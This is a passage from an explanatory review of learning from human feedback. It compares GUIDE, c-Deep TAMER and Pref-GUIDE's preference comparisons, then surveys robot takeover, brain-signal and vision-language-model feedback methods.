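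In the mazes, by contrast, an agent receives only penalties until it happens to reach the target. GUIDE's success rate there was up to 30% higher than plain DDPG's, and it reached DDPG's final level in about half the time. On average across all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than c-Deep TAMER's.

The Duke team also measured how much of the maze the agents uncovered in each episode of Find Treasure. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents explored faster than DDPG agents, but the DDPG agents had caught up by the end of training. Trainers could praise a good search before the agent had ever found the treasure. A program could do this too, and the team wrote one that rewarded the agent for exploring and, once the target was in view, for approaching it. They treated the agent trained this way as an upper bound on what human feedback could achieve.

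### What GUIDE's lead over c-Deep TAMER can show

GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER differ in several ways at once:

| | DDPG | c-Deep TAMER | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human feedback | None | Positive and negative buttons | A score at every step |
| Treatment of delay | None needed | Credit to a range of steps | One fixed shift |
| Considers later rewards | Yes | No | Yes |

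The lead of up to 40 points shows that GUIDE as a whole makes better use of 10 minutes of a trainer's time in these mazes. It does not show that scores given with a mouse are better than button presses, because the environment reward alone might account for much of the difference. A GUIDE agent learns from that reward whenever it reaches the treasure, even if the trainer is looking away, but a c-Deep TAMER agent learns from reaching the treasure only if the trainer responds.

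The comparison with DDPG is more informative because GUIDE uses the same learning method and environment reward. The main difference is the human feedback, so the improvement is good evidence that this feedback helped. To test whether the richer scores matter, the team could have added button presses to the environment reward or trained an agent on the mouse scores alone.

### Similar behaviour, different scores

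When the trainer leaves, a GUIDE agent depends on a network that predicts the trainer's scores. *Pref-GUIDE*, a follow-up by Ji and Chen, who had both worked on GUIDE, examined whether stored scores are reliable enough to train this network. They found that trainers had often given very different scores to similar behaviour.

Ji and Chen first used a pretrained image network to turn each short piece of play into a list of numbers, then arranged the pieces on a map so that similar ones lay close together. If scores depended only on behaviour, neighbouring pieces should have had similar scores, but most trainers' scores showed no such pattern. In one trainer's sessions, they also picked out pairs that looked nearly identical but lay at least 100 steps apart, and again found very different scores. The effect was weaker in Bowling than in the mazes.

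The map alone cannot explain the difference. Trainers may have raised their standards, as some trainers of the virtual dog seem to have done, but they may also have been inattentive or reacting to something that happened before the short piece of play. Ji and Chen's later experiments give some support to the idea that standards changed over time.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem for a network that predicts scores. Early in a maze session, the agent mostly stands still. When it starts to wander, the trainer is pleased and scores the wandering 0.5. Later, the agent often heads straight for unexplored corridors. The trainer has come to expect this and scores it only 0.2, while wandering now gets −0.3.

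| Behaviour | Early scores | Late scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 90 scores of 0.5 | 10 scores of −0.3 | 0.42 |
| Heading for unexplored corridors | None | 100 scores of 0.2 | 0.20 |

A network fitted to these averages predicts more praise for wandering, even though the trainer preferred the direct search whenever both occurred. An agent that learns from these predictions would get worse after the trainer left.

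### Comparisons within five seconds

Pref-GUIDE compares scores only within ten consecutive pieces of play, which cover five seconds, and assumes that the trainer's standards stay the same for that long. The ten pieces form 45 pairs. In each pair, the piece with the higher score counts as preferred. But if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the pair counts as a tie.

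A new reward model, r, then learns from the pairs. It treats the probability that the trainer prefers piece A to piece B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If r is 1 for A and 0 for B, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts r to make these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. In the example, the model learns from the late windows that direct search is better than wandering, and from the early ones that wandering is better than standing still, so the two lessons no longer conflict.

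The conversion loses the absolute level of the rewards, because the comparisons determine only the differences between them. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift would not affect a Deep TAMER agent, which only ranks the actions in one state, but it can affect an agent that adds up rewards over episodes of different lengths, because a higher reward at every step favors longer episodes.

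Ji and Chen tested the method on data from GUIDE's 50 trainers, without running new sessions. They continued training the agents from where the trainers had left them, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. With feedback from the 15 highest-scoring trainers, the agents did better than GUIDE's in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure, so comparisons did not make up for poor feedback.

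The agents performed worse when Ji and Chen drew pairs from the whole session instead of from five-second windows. This suggests that the trainers' standards shifted over time, because random carelessness would affect pairs from the same few seconds just as much as pairs from different parts of the session. Removing the rule for ties also made the agents worse.

In a second version, the reward models of all 50 trainers vote on which piece in each pair is better, and the strength of their agreement becomes the label for a new model. This version did better than plain DDPG, GUIDE and the first version in every task, and in both mazes it also did better than the hand-written reward that *GUIDE* had treated as an upper bound. Training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better still in Bowling, but worse than voting in the mazes. Fifty trainers who each give 10 minutes of feedback spend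 more than eight hours in total, so we can't tell from this result what one person can teach in a short session.

### What this means for Deep TAMER's buffer

Deep TAMER and c-Deep TAMER also fit a network to stored feedback, and both treat early feedback as no less correct than later feedback. Ji and Chen's results therefore make it more likely that old praise in the buffer holds such agents back when a trainer's standards rise.

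*Pref-GUIDE* did not test Deep TAMER, and the finding may apply less strongly to it because a Deep TAMER trainer can still punish the outdated behaviour, whereas a GUIDE agent in its second phase receives no new feedback.

Deep TAMER could not simply adopt the same remedy. Its trainers pressed a key about once every 1.25 seconds, or around four times in five seconds, and each press meant either "good" or "bad". Two presses of "good" give no reason to prefer one action to the other, so many of the pairs would be ties. Comparisons need graded feedback like that collected by GUIDE. Alternatively, the algorithm could discard old presses, but it would then have less feedback to learn from.

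### People who take over from the robot

Recent work with real robots often requires people to do more than judge the agent's behaviour. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a Franka arm learns from several cameras while a person watches and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. The algorithm uses these interventions as information about the person's preferences, and combines them with a reward for completing the task. The three tasks were pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag.

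*Training in Deployment* (2026) describes TIDE, a system in which a robot starts with a pretrained policy and keeps learning while it works. A person takes over whenever the robot goes wrong. TIDE labels each stretch of movement by whether the person or the policy produced it, and trains on both kinds without reward. On four real tasks, it did better than both the starting policy and a policy trained with additional data collected beforehand. Its final performance was about the same as that of a baseline that kept its policy fixed during deployment, but TIDE's improvements became available while the robot was still working. In a bit-insertion task, people had to intervene less and less as the session went on.

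By taking over, a trainer can show the robot what to do, which isn't possible with praise or a mouse score. But the trainer must be able to operate the arm. Deep TAMER was appealing in 2017 because trainers could use it to teach a game they played only moderately well, and systems that depend on takeovers lose much of that advantage.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) replaces the trainer's presses with passive brain signals, so the person does not have to speak or move. A sensor on the head measures changes in blood flow, and the agent learns from a small set of recordings instead of a live session. As with facial expressions, the system must first infer from an indirect signal whether the person approves.

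### A vision-language model in the trainer's place

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can also judge an agent's actions. Fatigue does not affect its judgements, but each one costs money, so the number of judgements still matters.

*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026) tested several kinds of feedback on five simulated surgical tasks. In the main method, the model looks at a few images from an attempt and identifies which phase of the task the robot reached and when it first got there. The following success rates are averages over the five tasks:

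| Feedback | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward for completing the task only | 12.3% |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 27.9% |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 35.0% |
| Phase and first arrival | 75.2% |
| Feedback with privileged information from the simulator | 88.6% |

In a separate test with the same vision-language model, GPT-5.4, asking for the phase and first arrival instead of a single score raised the success rate from 76.8% to 84.2%. Only the form of the answer changed, so this test isolates the effect of the form of feedback better than the comparison between GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER does. A single score can also work well, so the low result for ratings in the table is probably not due only to the use of numbers.

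The feedback for all five tasks took 960 requests with seven images each and cost about $7.20. Scoring every step would have required about 13 times as many images. The agents still needed 120,000 updates in simulation, compared with about 1,100 to 1,400 in a c-Deep TAMER session, so inexpensive feedback does not make a robot learn in minutes.

*CoachSI* (2026) uses a vision-language model to instruct a robot when it gets stuck. The model takes the camera images as input and outputs the next step. The robot's policy then trains on the resulting attempts so that it can later work without these instructions.

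| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 47.4% |
| Pretrained policy, with the coach present during the test | 41.9% |
| Further training on human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Further training on its own successes, without a coach | 51.9% |
| Further training with a coach that sees only camera images | 56.8% |
| Further training with a coach that also knows the exact state | 59.3% |

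Training the policy on its own successes improved it by 4.5 percentage points, and the image-only coach added another 4.9. The coach's instructions lowered the success rate when given during the test, at an average of 43 requests per attempt, but during training they led the robot to try things worth learning from. These instructions carry more information than a press of "good" or "bad". The policy was also succeeding almost half the time before the coaching began, whereas Deep TAMER and Deep COACH agents had to learn their behaviour from scratch.
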